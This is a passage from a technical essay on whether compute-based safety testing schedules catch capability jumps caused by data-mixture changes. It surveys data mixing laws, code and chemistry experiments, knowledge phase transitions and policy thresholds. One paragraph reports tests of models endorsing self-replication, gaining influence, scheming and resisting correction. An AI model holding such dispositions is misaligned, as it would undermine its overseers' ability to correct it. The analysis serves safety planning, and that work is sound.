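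The results were different for regional varieties of English. Held and colleagues measured loss on written texts from the International Corpus of English, which collects comparable samples from different countries. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with American English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percent for Canadian English, hardly changed for Singaporean English, and widened by 0.3 to 0.8 percent for Nigerian English and 0.5 to 0.9 percent for Sri Lankan English. In models trained on CommonPile, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a percentage point of each other, but at 10^20 FLOP they were about 5 and 2 percent behind American English. In models trained on DCLM, Canadian English started behind Sri Lankan English and overtook it at about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, so a comparison at one small scale would have put them in the wrong order for larger models.

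The rate of improvement correlated strongly with the number of speakers online (0.82 to 0.84, depending on the corpus), but the starting level had no clear relation to the number of speakers. Having ten times as many speakers was associated with a rate that was better by 0.3 to 0.4 percent per tenfold increase in compute. If scarce text slows improvement in this way, a hazardous field with little training text will tend to fall behind the average as models grow. A testing schedule based on the average would then test for that field too early, which wastes effort but does no harm. The danger comes when a developer adds text from the field, because a faster rate of improvement would bring a larger advantage with each increase in scale. Held and colleagues did not test this, and they leave to future work whether adding targeted data can reverse a widening gap.

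Their follow-up on regional English raises a separate problem with using a single number to measure scale. Increasing model size while keeping the amount of data constant shifted the gaps between varieties much as before. Training a model of constant size on more data improved performance on all varieties together and left the gaps the same. Two models with the same effective compute can therefore have different strengths in rarer kinds of text if one is larger and the other trained for longer.

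The researchers also measured how likely models were to endorse statements associated with risky behavior, using 154 sets of test questions that Anthropic had generated with a language model. Endorsement of self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence rose with compute. Endorsement of scheming and of resisting correction mostly stayed flat or fell, and resistance to correction fell faster on the two web-based corpora than on CommonPile. A model can agree with a statement without being able to act on it, so these results are weak evidence about hazardous knowledge. They do show that some behaviors do not rise with general scale, and that the corpus affects how fast they change.

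### What a fixed margin assumes

If the training recipe stays the same, a fourfold increase in compute applies equally to every field, and ability in each field improves along its own scaling curve. Ability may grow more in one field than in another, but the developer can fit each curve and plan for the gains.

The results on exam subjects and regional English are much weaker evidence about what happens when the mixture changes. DCLM had been filtered for quality and part of Nemotron-CC was synthetic, but each of the three corpora stayed the same at every budget. The researchers did not increase or remove the data from any one field to see how loss on that field changed. Only experiments that make such changes can show whether scale makes up for them.

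The compute budgets were also small, and the trend cannot continue unchanged to the frontier. A line through the two Nemotron-CC ratios reaches equality at about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, just beyond the largest runs. At 10^25 FLOP, 100,000 times the top budget, the same line would put the humanities loss about 40 percent below the science loss. That gap is implausible for two sets of exam questions whose losses were nearly equal in the largest runs. Because the formula has no floor, it cannot be used to predict where the curve will bend.

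So the safety margin has to do most of the work when recipes change. Suppose a model passes its assessment with a margin of M in effective compute, and the next assessment comes after an increase of T. Let r be the extra gain in the hazardous field, beyond the general gain, that comes from changes to the recipe. The field stays below its threshold until the next assessment if

T × r ≤ M

With a sixfold margin and a fourfold trigger, r can be at most 1.5. The fall of 0.1 nats in the earlier worked example was equivalent to about twice the compute on the field's own curve, but it barely changed the average loss. With r = 2, the field would have advanced eightfold by the next assessment, well beyond the sixfold margin.

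Held and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how large r can be when no one tries to favor a field. At the top budget, humanities loss was 12 percent behind science and engineering on DCLM and 4 percent behind on Nemotron-CC. At the rate humanities loss fell on Nemotron-CC, the difference between the two corpora is worth roughly 1.7 times the compute. A developer who switched from one corpus to the other could use up the whole allowance on a broad field like the humanities. Few developers replace their entire corpus between assessments, but when they replace part of it, a small field can change much more than a broad one.

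The allowance covers every change since the last comprehensive assessment, and the changes multiply. Two new recipes that each give a field an extra factor of 1.3 give it 1.69 together. If assessments are six months apart and effective compute grows fourfold between them, r can grow by a factor of 1.5 per interval, or 2.25 per year. Anthropic's estimate for algorithmic progress in general was a factor of 2.8 per year. The margin is therefore enough only if recipe changes favor a hazardous field more slowly than better algorithms improve models overall. The sixfold figure must also be sound, and nothing else can use it up, although the same margin has to absorb errors in the tests and any abilities that testers failed to draw out.

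Gradual change is easier to handle than sudden change. A late training phase or a round of continued pretraining that is rich in specialized text can use up the allowance in one step, well before effective compute has increased fourfold and a new assessment is due.

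## The view that the data mixture must be counted separately

The opposing view is that to judge what a model knows about a field, a developer needs to know both how much compute went into training and how much of the training text came from that field. If so, two models with the same effective compute can differ widely in their knowledge of virology, and a schedule based only on compute will treat them alike. The technical support for this view comes from data mixing laws, which are formulas that predict the loss in each domain from the domains' shares of the training text. Researchers developed them to find mixtures that make models better overall, and tested them mainly on large sources such as code, books and web pages.

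### Equal compute, different models

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 64 models with a billion weights each in *REGMIX*. Each model was trained on 25 billion tokens, using about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, and only the mixture differed. The text came from 17 parts of the Pile, an open collection that includes code, patents, medical papers and web pages. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the worst model scored 18.9 percent and the best 33.5. The average over 13 tests varied much less, from 43.7 to 47.9 percent. Comparing the best and worst of 64 models exaggerates the spread on any one test because some of it is chance, but a gap of 14.6 points at equal compute is large.

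Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, report a case in which the model with the lower average loss did worse on an exam. They trained models with 7 billion weights on 150 billion tokens each, drawn from the same seven sources in different shares. They chose one mixture to minimize the average loss over those sources, and the resulting model had the lowest average loss but scored 32 percent on the MMLU exam. They chose another to minimize the loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that was not part of the training text, and that model scored 37 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so both models were weak, and a five-point gap between single runs is only suggestive.

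A small field's share can also rise a great deal without anyone intending it. Developers of multilingual models often use temperature sampling, one of the simple rules that Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, survey. The developer raises each source's natural share pᵢ to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1:

hᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

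A temperature T of 1 keeps the natural shares, and higher values make them more equal. Developers of several well-known models used 1.43 or 3.33 to balance languages. If one source supplies 0.1 percent of the text and a single other source supplies the rest, T = 1.43 raises the small source's share to 0.8 percent and T = 3.33 raises it to 11 percent. If the sources were subject fields and virology were the small one, the same temperatures would multiply its share at least eightfold.

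### Formulas for the loss in one domain

In the formulas below, Lᵢ is the loss in domain i and hⱼ is the share of training tokens from source j.

The exponential law comes from *Data Mixing Laws*:

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ·exp(tᵢ₁·h₁ + tᵢ₂·h₂ + … + tᵢₙ·hₙ)

where:

- cᵢ is the loss that remains whatever the mixture.
- kᵢ sets how much the mixture matters in domain i.
- tᵢⱼ is the effect of text from source j on domain i. A negative value means that the text lowers the loss.

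The researchers arrived at this form by training small models on five mixtures of GitHub code and web text. When they subtracted a constant from the loss and took the logarithm, the results fell on a straight line against the share of each source. (The shares add up to 1, so adding the same constant to every t and shrinking k to match leaves the predictions unchanged, and only the differences between the coefficients matter.) They later fitted the law to five broad groups of text from the Pile. The loss on each group generally depended mainly on text from that group, though dialogue lowered the loss on internet text and symbolic data raised the loss on prose. This pattern is good evidence for counting data separately, because it means that more text of other kinds is a poor substitute for text from the field.

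Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, use a power law in the domain's own share:

Lᵢ = (Aᵢ ÷ hᵢ^αᵢ) × (Bᵢ ÷ s^βᵢ + Cᵢ)

Here s is the number of training steps and the other letters are fitted constants. A tenfold increase in the share multiplies the loss by 10^(−α), whether the field's share starts at 0.01 percent or 5 percent. The law leaves out the shares of the other sources, so for the Pile's 22 domains at a fixed length of training, it has 44 coefficients, while the exponential law has 528.

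The additive law of Shukor and colleagues adds a term for the mixture to the usual scaling law:

Lᵢ = E + 1 ÷ (C₁·h₁^γ₁ + … + Cₙ·hₙ^γₙ) + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The terms in N (the number of weights) and D (the number of training tokens) shrink toward zero as the model and its data grow, but the mixture term depends on neither. If the law holds at every scale, a model trained on too little text from a field has a higher minimum loss in that field, which more compute cannot lower.

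The same researchers tried a joint law, in which A and B also depend on the mixture, and a full law, in which the exponents do too. On language models, the average prediction error was 1.39 percent for the additive law, 1.30 percent for the joint law and 1.21 percent for the full law. The small gain from varying the exponents fits Liu and Gore's hypothesis that the data mostly changes the coefficient of a scaling law. Larger effects are possible in theory. In a simplified regression problem, *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) derives an exponent that stays the same when a developer adds similar data in proportion, but can change when the two datasets differ in structure.

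REGMIX is the simplest approach. Its linear version is

Lᵢ = w₀ + w₁·h₁ + … + wₙ·hₙ

where each w measures how much the loss changes as that source's share grows. Liu and colleagues also fitted a set of decision trees, which can capture bends and interactions that a straight line misses.

### Why the mixture would have this effect

The four laws describe curves without explaining them. Dai and Zheng derived a formula from their picture of domains that share common skills and differ in rare ones:

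Lᵢ ≈ cᵢ·xᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ·(D·hᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ

xᵢ is how far the model gets through a field's skills, ordered from most common to rarest, before it runs out of capacity. It grows with the field's share of the data, which leaves less capacity for other fields. The middle term depends on D·hᵢ, the number of tokens from the field, because a model learns a skill more accurately when it sees more examples. In that term, 1 percent of a trillion tokens has the same effect as 0.1 percent of ten trillion.

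When the model is large and the domains have similar exponents, xᵢ grows roughly as hᵢ^(1/(bᵢ+1)) for a small field. Substituting this into the first term makes that term proportional to hᵢ^(−bᵢ/(bᵢ+1)), a power law in the field's own share, much like BiMix. Unlike in the additive law, the floor Eᵢ does not depend on the mixture, which matters for testing because a field with any text at all could in principle reach the same floor, given enough scale.

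### How the laws are fitted and how well they predict

To fit any of these laws, researchers train many small models on different mixtures, record the loss in each domain, and search for the coefficients that best reproduce the measured losses.

*Data Mixing Laws* fitted its mixing law to 24 mixtures of code, books and web text and tested it on 8 others. The average error on the test mixtures was 0.037 nats for code and less than 0.01 for books and web text. A guess halfway between the highest and lowest loss would have missed by 0.88 nats on code and by 0.10 to 0.13 on the other two. For larger models, the researchers first extrapolate each mixture's loss to more training steps, then to more weights, and fit the mixing law to the results.

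Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, independently checked the exponential form with models of 160 million weights on six combinations of sources. On average, it explained 99.1 percent of the variation in loss (an R² of 0.991). With ten extra training runs, mixtures chosen using the law beat equal shares in four of the six cases, but did clearly worse on all seven sources together. The researchers suspect that ten runs were too few to estimate so many coefficients. The formula is of little use to a developer who cannot do enough training runs to fit it, and each hazardous field added as a separate domain needs its own coefficients.

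The BiMix law predicted the loss at the end of a run from earlier checkpoints with an average error below 0.2 percent. Predicting the loss for new mixtures was harder. Ge and colleagues fitted the law to four mixtures and tested it on two others. On the Pile, the average R² was about 0.97, but it was 0.79 in the worst domain. These figures cover successive checkpoints in a run, so they partly reflect how well the law tracks training time.

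Shukor and colleagues fitted the additive law to models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion weights and used it to predict losses at 3 billion. The error ranged from 0.31 percent on web text to 4.45 percent on Wikipedia. At a loss of 2.5 nats, a 4.45 percent error is 0.11 nats, about as large as the changes in loss on a small field that a safety team would want to detect.

Liu and colleagues trained 512 tiny models of a million weights each and used them to predict how the 64 larger models would rank on web-text loss. The rank correlation was 0.88 for the linear formula and 0.97 for the trees. A developer can use such a method to predict which of two mixtures will give a model the lower loss in a field, but not how much lower.

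Dai and Zheng compared the approaches on those same 64 models, with some mixtures held out for testing:

| Law | Average relative error | Average error in nats | Coefficients for 17 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2.2% | 0.052 | 595 |
| Exponential | 7.0% | 0.059 | 323 |
| BiMix | 3.0% | 0.144 | 34 |
| REGMIX (trees) | 6.5% | 0.136 | 289 |
| Dai and Zheng | 1.5% | 0.034 | 85 |

The exponential law has the worst relative error but a fairly small error in nats. Its errors are probably concentrated in domains with low loss, where a small error in nats is a large percentage. BiMix shows the opposite pattern, which suggests that its errors are concentrated where the loss is high.

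Researchers don't yet know how well such fits apply to larger models. Dai and Zheng fitted their formula to models with 122 million weights and used it to choose a mixture for a model with a billion. That mixture did as well as the one chosen with the additive law, which was based on runs at several scales, including the billion-weight scale. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) points out that the exponential law has no term for model size, and tests a replacement on models with up to 55 billion weights, of which about 1.2 billion are active for any one token. Chen, Miao and colleagues list poor transfer between domains, models and validation sets among the field's main unsolved problems.

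### A field that grows from 0.1 to 1 percent

Suppose virology supplies 0.1 percent of the training text and a developer raises it to 1 percent. The other sources shrink by only 0.9 percent, so their effect can stay inside the constants. With illustrative values of c = 1.8, k = 0.8 and t = −20, the exponential law gives

- at 0.1 percent: 1.8 + 0.8·exp(−0.02) = 2.58 nats
- at 1 percent: 1.8 + 0.8·exp(−0.2) = 2.45 nats

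A power law of the BiMix type with an exponent of 0.03, starting from the same 2.58, gives 2.58 × 10^(−0.03) = 2.41 nats. For the additive law, suppose that E and the two scale terms total 1.8, that the other sources contribute 1.25 to the sum in the denominator, and that virology contributes 0.8·h^0.5. The loss then falls from 2.58 to 2.55. The table extends all three curves:

| Share of virology | Exponential | BiMix type | Additive |
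|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60 | infinite | 2.60 |
| 0.001% | 2.60 | 2.97 | 2.60 |
| 0.01% | 2.60 | 2.77 | 2.59 |
| 0.1% | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 1% | 2.45 | 2.41 | 2.55 |
| 10% | 1.91 | 2.25 | 2.47 |

With 1 nat of reducible loss and a compute exponent of 0.15, as in the earlier examples, raising the field's share of the data from 0.1 to 1 percent has the same effect on the field's loss as multiplying compute by 2.5 under the exponential law, 3.5 under the power law and 1.2 under the additive law. If the safety margin is sixfold and a fourfold increase in compute triggers a new assessment, there is room for an extra factor of 1.5. Whether this change in the data would use up the margin before the next assessment therefore depends on the formula and its coefficients.

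The laws' predictions differ even more for filtering. If a developer removes nine tenths of the virology text, taking it from 0.1 to 0.01 percent of the mixture, the loss rises by 0.014 nats under the exponential law and by 0.18 under the power law. The exponential curve is almost a straight line near zero, so removing the last traces of text affects the loss about as much as removing any other equal amount. Under the power law, each tenfold cut raises the loss by the same 7 percent, so removing even the last traces has a large effect.

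The power law divides by zero when a domain's share is zero and predicts an infinite loss, so BiMix cannot describe complete filtering. *Data Mixing Laws* rejects power laws for this reason. A model trained on no text from a domain still does passably on it, because it carries over what it learned elsewhere. The additive law avoids the problem because the other sources keep its denominator above zero. Dai and Zheng's formula has the same problem as the power law because its middle term also divides by the share, and they had to leave out zero-share observations when fitting laws of this kind.

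The exponential law predicts a finite loss with no virology data, but that prediction may be far too low. With the values above, the law predicts that removing every virology document raises the loss by 0.016 nats. For complete filtering to raise it by 0.3 nats with the same c and k, t would have to be about −470. A developer could not estimate such a coefficient from a fit to code or web text, and would have to train models with and without virology data.

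### Doubts about using the laws for hazardous fields

The main objection comes from a plot in REGMIX, which shows the loss of million-parameter models in each domain against that domain's share of the training data. If a power law held, the points would lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes. They nearly do for a collection of mathematics exercises whose text is unlike anything else in the Pile. For most domains, including web text, the points are scattered, and a domain's share alone predicts little about its loss.

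This counts heavily against BiMix, which uses only the domain's own share, but much less against the exponential and additive laws, which take every share as an input. The models in the plot differed in all their shares at once, so we would expect scatter if related text also matters. The plot also counts against tracking compute alone, since all of those models had the same compute and their losses still varied. Virology's own share may therefore be too narrow a measure. A developer who removes virology papers but doubles immunology and cell biology might change the loss on virology less than the drop in virology's share suggests.

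The narrow range of shares tested is a more serious problem. *Data Mixing Laws* varied shares in steps of 12.5 percentage points, so its three-source study tested nothing between zero and 12.5 percent. Shukor and colleagues kept every source above 10 percent when they fitted their law. Liu and colleagues chose mixtures meant to cover shares from 0 to 100 percent, but they checked their predictions for loss on web text, not on a small field. Ge and colleagues tested shares from 0.07 to 73 percent and warn that their law may fail at the extremes. Their lowest share was for the mathematics exercises that gave REGMIX its near-straight line, and virology overlaps with related subjects far more than those exercises do.

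A good fit at large shares does not show how loss behaves at small ones. For example, an exponential law with c = 1.8, k = 0.8 and t = −3 gives a loss of 2.39 nats at a share of 10 percent and 1.98 at 50 percent. A power law through the same two points has an exponent of 0.118, and between them the two curves differ by at most 0.035 nats, about the average error of the best law in Dai and Zheng's comparison. But as the field's share rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, the loss falls by 0.02 nats under the exponential law and by 0.98 under the power law. A developer with runs only between 10 and 50 percent could not tell which forecast to trust.

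The usual experiments also don't reflect how developers handle scarce text. Shukor and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of fresh text from each source and a mixture that stays fixed throughout training. Raising virology to 1 percent of a large run may mean repeating the same papers many times, and a model learns less from repeated text than from new text. Developers also tend to save specialized text for late in training.

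The laws are strong evidence that the mixture is a separate variable, but weak support for any particular forecast about a hazardous field. To get a usable forecast, a developer would have to vary that field's share of the training data between zero and about 1 percent across a set of small models, then check the result on a larger one.

### Policies that treat specialized data separately

A few policies have already considered the kind of training data as well as the amount of compute. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

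METR's pre-frontier framework requires that a model not be specially trained on chemical or biological data. A developer cannot meet this requirement by showing that the model is small or that its average performance is modest. Deciding what counts as special training is difficult. A separate training phase on virology papers clearly counts, but a sampling rule that happens to raise biology from 0.1 to 0.8 percent of a general corpus is harder to classify, even though the mixing laws suggest that the increase could matter.

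More recent rules rely mostly on compute. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, regardless of what text they were trained on. The European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, gives more consideration to data. It presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, but the European Commission can designate a model below that level based on criteria that include the quality or size of the dataset. Developers must also document where their training data came from and how they filtered it, which could help a regulator spot an unusual mixture.

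A rule that applies only when one field makes up most of the training data, like the one in the 2023 order, misses general models. If 1 percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus is biology, the model trains on 100 billion biology tokens, possibly more than a specialized model's entire training set. Dai and Zheng's formula depends on the number of tokens from the field as well as their share of the data, so a threshold on that number would catch cases that the majority rule misses.

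## What adding code, science text and synthetic data does to specific skills

The mixing laws predict that training a model on more text from a field will lower its loss in that field. To test how this affects skills, researchers can train models of the same size on the same number of tokens and change only the mixture. They have done this most often with code, and less often with chemistry and medicine. None of the experiments below raised the share of virology, weapons or hacking material, so they apply to hazardous knowledge only by analogy.

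### Code

Code made up 4.5 percent of the training text for Meta's Llama 2 and 17 percent for Llama 3, as Aryabumi, Su and colleagues note in *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2025). To test the effect of more code, they trained six models with 470 million weights on 200 billion tokens each. Code made up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent of the tokens, and ordinary text made up the rest.

The model without code scored zero on two tests of writing short Python functions. The score rose steadily with the share of code, and the model with 25 percent code reached 38 percent of the code-only model's score. Compared with the model without code, the model with 25 percent scored 3.4 percent higher on reasoning in ordinary language and 3.4 percent lower on general knowledge, so an average of those two results would have shown no change. The drop in general knowledge grew to 31 percent at 75 percent code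 and 86 percent in the code-only model, whose reasoning score also fell by 18 percent.

A small amount of code late in training also improved programming performance. Aryabumi and colleagues took a model already trained on a good deal of code and trained it on another 40 billion tokens of high-quality text while lowering the learning rate. The programming score rose by 20 percent when a fifth of this text was code, but did not rise when none of it was. The 8 billion code tokens were less than 2 percent of everything the model had trained on.

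The kind of code also mattered. In a model trained only on code, replacing a tenth of the code with synthetic Python problems that had formally verified solutions raised the programming score by 45 percent and the reasoning score by 9 percent. Both mixtures were entirely code, so a developer who tracked only the share of code would have missed the gain.

Some models trained on half code throughout, while others switched to mostly ordinary text partway through. The models that switched scored lower on programming, by about a third at 470 million weights and by 43 to 46 percent at 2.8 billion. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but this widening gap contrasts with the results for exam subjects, where gaps narrowed as models grew.

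Later studies agree that moderate amounts of code can help with other kinds of reasoning, but disagree about which kinds. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pools results from existing models and estimates that 15 to 25 percent code is best for reasoning in ordinary language. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) compares mixtures with 25, 35 and 45 percent code, using models with 240 million weights trained on 12 billion tokens and models with a billion weights trained on 52 billion. In the larger models, a higher share of code correlated with lower scores on a test of everyday physical intuition (−0.77) and higher scores on a test of social reasoning (0.51). On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was slightly positive in the small models but strongly negative in the larger ones, so the small models' results would have misled a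 developer planning a larger model.

These correlations do not isolate the effect of code. As code rose from 25 to 45 percent of the mixture, web text fell from 65 to 25 percent, and reference material such as encyclopedia articles and scientific papers rose from 10 to 30 percent. Web text is full of descriptions of everyday situations, so the reduction in it could explain the lower scores on physical intuition just as well.

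Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, asked the reverse question, whether ordinary text helps a model learn code. They trained models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion weights on 2 to 128 billion tokens of code. One series used only code, and the other two added text until it made up 30 or 70 percent of the mixture. They compared models trained on the same amount of code, so a model with 70 percent text used about 3.3 times as much compute as its code-only counterpart.

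The extra text lowered the loss on code only when the model was small and code was scarce. In models with 0.94 billion weights, training on code alone gave the lowest loss at every amount of code, even though the models with added text used more compute. The benefit for small models is less certain. It is clearest at 32 million weights, well below the smallest model the researchers trained, so it depends on a fitted curve.

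This is good evidence that general training doesn't substitute for text from the field. But code is an extreme case because it looks so unlike prose. Virology overlaps with the rest of biology, so extra biology text would probably help more with virology than prose does with code.

### What can be inferred about cyber skills

A model must be able to read and write programs to do much to attack software, so adding code to the training data should improve one prerequisite for cyberattacks. Aryabumi and colleagues tested whether models could complete short functions, and Luo and colleagues measured loss on a company's production code. Neither study included a security task, so the results support little more than the claim that coding ability improves.

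Finding a flaw in a large program requires knowing how software fails, and exploiting it can take many steps with tools that return unexpected results. Models may learn these skills mainly in post-training, or from security text that makes up a tiny part of a code corpus. A model could therefore get much better at programming with only a small gain in cyber skills, while adding a little security text could greatly improve its cyber skills with little effect on its programming.

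Programming scores are also an imperfect guide because they can reflect familiarity with the test's format. In *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026), every mixture is 70 percent general Python code, and the other 30 percent varies. One source for that 30 percent is programming instructions with solutions, in much the same format as the test, so a model trained on more of it might score higher for that reason. The same could be true of a model that improved on security exercises after training on solved ones.

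### Chemistry and other specialized text

The clearest experiment on a scientific field is in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI. The team trained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens of mostly general text. Between 0 and 5 percent of those tokens came from a chemistry collection of about 300 million tokens, repeated as needed to fill that share. At 5 percent, the model went through the collection about 33 times. The team did the same with music notation and mathematical proofs.

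At the end of pretraining, models with and without the specialized text had about the same loss on general text. The team then fine-tuned every model on the specialized collection until its loss on held-out text from that field stopped falling. The models that had already seen the collection during pretraining did better:

| Added text | Reduction in the field's loss | Equivalent increase in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a model with 3 billion weights |
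|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40x | 23% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56x | 133% |
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75x | 81% |

A model without early chemistry text needed 1.4 times as many pretraining tokens to match the chemistry reduction, even though that reduction looks small. A sixfold safety margin and a fourfold trigger leave a 1.5-fold allowance for extra gains in one field. The chemistry gain would use up most of that allowance, and the gains in the other two fields would exceed it.

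These multiples probably understate the difference at the end of pretraining, because the models without specialized text started fine-tuning with a higher loss and then caught up somewhat. The team attributes the modest result for chemistry to the similarity between chemistry text and ordinary web text. If a hazardous specialty is rarer on the web than general chemistry, adding text about it could have a larger effect, but the team did not test that in this experiment. The follow-up test also used general chemistry questions, and a model with 2 percent chemistry text beat the baseline on them at most training lengths.

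The experiment also weakens the objection that mixing laws don't suit small fields because developers would have to repeat scarce text until it stopped being useful. During fine-tuning, held-out loss began to rise after about five passes through the collection. During pretraining, the model could make dozens of passes without harm, because the general text mixed in with the specialized documents kept it from simply memorizing them. A few hundred million tokens can therefore make up several percent of the training mixture in a run of this length. The best share is lower in longer runs, since the same share means more repetition. Some developers limit repetition directly. Chen and colleagues describe UniMax, a sampling rule that caps how many times any source repeats.

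### A scaling law for continued pretraining

Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, worked out how the result of continued pretraining depends on the balance between general and specialized text. They took open models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion weights and trained them on between 0.1 and 26 billion more tokens, with nine different shares of specialized text. They did this separately for code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine. Their formula is

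L = E + A ÷ N^α + B·h^η ÷ D^β + C ÷ (h + ε)^γ

where:

- L is the loss on held-out text of one kind, either specialized or general, and h is that kind's share of the new training text.
- N is the number of weights and D is the number of new training tokens.
- ε is a small constant that keeps the last term finite when the share is zero.
- The remaining letters are fitted constants.

The last term shrinks as the share grows. The third term makes additional tokens more useful when the share is high, as the researchers observed. The formula explained an average of more than 97 percent of the variation in loss across the six fields. When they fitted it to two model sizes and used it to predict loss at the third size, it still explained about 95 percent of the variation in specialized loss and 97 percent in general loss.

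Developers can use the law to improve a model in one field while keeping its general performance nearly constant. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the usual procedure, in which the developer chooses the share that gives the lowest specialized loss while keeping the relative increase in general loss below a limit T. If a model being trained to improve at chemistry starts with a general loss of 2.6 nats and T is 1 percent, its general loss may rise by up to 0.026 nats. At α = 0.15 and R = 1.0, as in the earlier examples, a rise of that size would lower its effective compute by about 16 percent.

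A testing schedule based on aggregate loss is badly suited to this kind of training, because the developer has looked for a mixture that changes loss in the target field as much as possible while keeping the change in average loss small.

Que and colleagues also propose a version of their law for new fields that needs less compute. They add a coefficient for how easily a model learns a field, which they estimate from the model's initial loss on that field and how fast the loss falls early in training. After fitting the law to four fields, they predicted the loss in the other two with about 1 percent of the usual training compute. A safety team might use a similar short run to estimate how quickly a model would learn a hazardous field.

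Applying the law to hazardous knowledge would require extrapolating in two ways. All six fields tested are benign, and only medicine is close to the biology that concerns safety teams. The smallest nonzero share tested was 10 percent, far more than a field like virology makes up in a general corpus. A phase of continued pretraining could easily have a share that high, so the law is more relevant there than to ordinary pretraining.

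### Why knowledge from a rare source can jump

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that a model can learn almost nothing from a source that makes up less than a critical share of its training data, but most of the source's content just above that share. A smooth formula implies a gradual increase instead. The researchers invented 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, wrote these facts up in short biographies with varied wording, and mixed the biographies with educational web text. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it completed a sentence with exactly the right answer.

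Models with 70 million weights, trained on 32 billion tokens, recalled almost nothing from the biographies when these made up 10 to 25 percent of the text. Above 30 percent, accuracy began to climb. Models with 410 million weights, given four times as many biographies to learn, stayed near zero up to a share of 30 percent and reached 80 percent accuracy at 40 percent. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights also had thresholds. Training for longer made little difference. At a share of 20 percent, the smallest model still recalled almost nothing after 16 times as much training, which included each biography about 3,000 times.

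When the researchers kept the share constant and made the model larger, accuracy again stayed near zero up to a certain size, then rose quickly to more than 60 percent.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to a model's limited capacity. Training pushes the model to use its capacity wherever that lowers the average loss most. Suppose a model has room for a little more information, which could lower the loss on web text by 0.0003 nats or the loss on biographies by 0.002 nats. If biographies are 10 percent of the mixture, learning more about web text lowers the average loss by 0.9 × 0.0003, or 0.00027 nats, while learning more biographies lowers it by 0.1 × 0.002, or 0.00020 nats, so the model learns more about web text. At 15 percent, the figures are 0.00026 and 0.00030, and the model learns biographies instead. The threshold in this example is about 13 percent.

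All the biographies are equally common and equally hard to learn, so once one is worth learning, the rest are too. A larger model has a lower threshold because it has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, and further capacity spent there brings less. If the loss on web text follows a power law in model size with exponent α, the rarest fact that a model will learn has a frequency of

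f ∝ 1 ÷ M^(α + 1)

where M is the model's capacity, which is roughly proportional to its number of weights. The researchers measured α as 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. In a direct test, the exponent was 1.152. A model ten times as large should therefore learn facts 14 to 19 times as rare. Tests of Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models on questions drawn from Wikidata broadly fit a power law as well, with Wikipedia page views standing in for how often each fact appears in the training text.

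By the same reasoning, the average loss doesn't show when a model has crossed the threshold. At that point, a small amount of capacity lowers the average equally whether the model uses it for web text or for biographies. So the average loss keeps falling smoothly while the model goes from knowing almost nothing in the biographies to knowing almost everything. The jump does show up in the loss measured on the biographies alone.

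The 30 percent threshold depends on how often each fact appears, so it is also relevant to a field that supplies only 0.1 percent of the text. With 320,000 biographies at a total share of 30 percent, each one makes up about a millionth of the mixture. If the relationship holds for much smaller collections, the threshold for 320 biographies would be a total share of 0.03 percent, which gives each one the same frequency. A model could therefore learn a small body of specialized material at a small share if the material repeats the same facts often enough.

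To demonstrate this, the researchers trained models with 410 million weights on a mix of web text and 1.28 million biographies. Even when biographies made up 30 percent of the mix, which noticeably harmed general performance, accuracy on them was near zero. When the researchers kept only about half of the biographies and repeated those more often, accuracy over the full set rose to between 37 and 40 percent, with general performance within acceptable limits. Anyone predicting the models' knowledge from the number of distinct documents in the field would have wrongly expected the full set to produce higher accuracy.

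Real fields probably behave less abruptly, as Gu and colleagues note. The facts in a virology corpus vary in frequency and difficulty, so they would cross their thresholds at different points, and the field's average could improve smoothly. The theory also assumes that the two kinds of text have no information in common, but a model can infer some virology from cell biology. The jump is therefore more plausible for a particular fact or procedure than for a whole field. In a separate experiment, the researchers found a similar jump for one simple mathematical task, calculating the slope of a line.

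Thresholds are a serious problem for forecasts from mixing laws fitted to small models. If a field's facts are too rare for any of those models to learn, changing the field's share of the training data will appear to have no effect, but a larger model trained on the same mixture may still learn those facts.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data can make a fact appear more often in the training data without adding a new source. A developer can ask a model to rephrase documents in clear prose, turn them into questions and answers, or write textbook chapters on chosen subjects. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared all three with unfiltered web text. They trained more than a thousand models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens, and measured the loss on natural English text from 15 sources.

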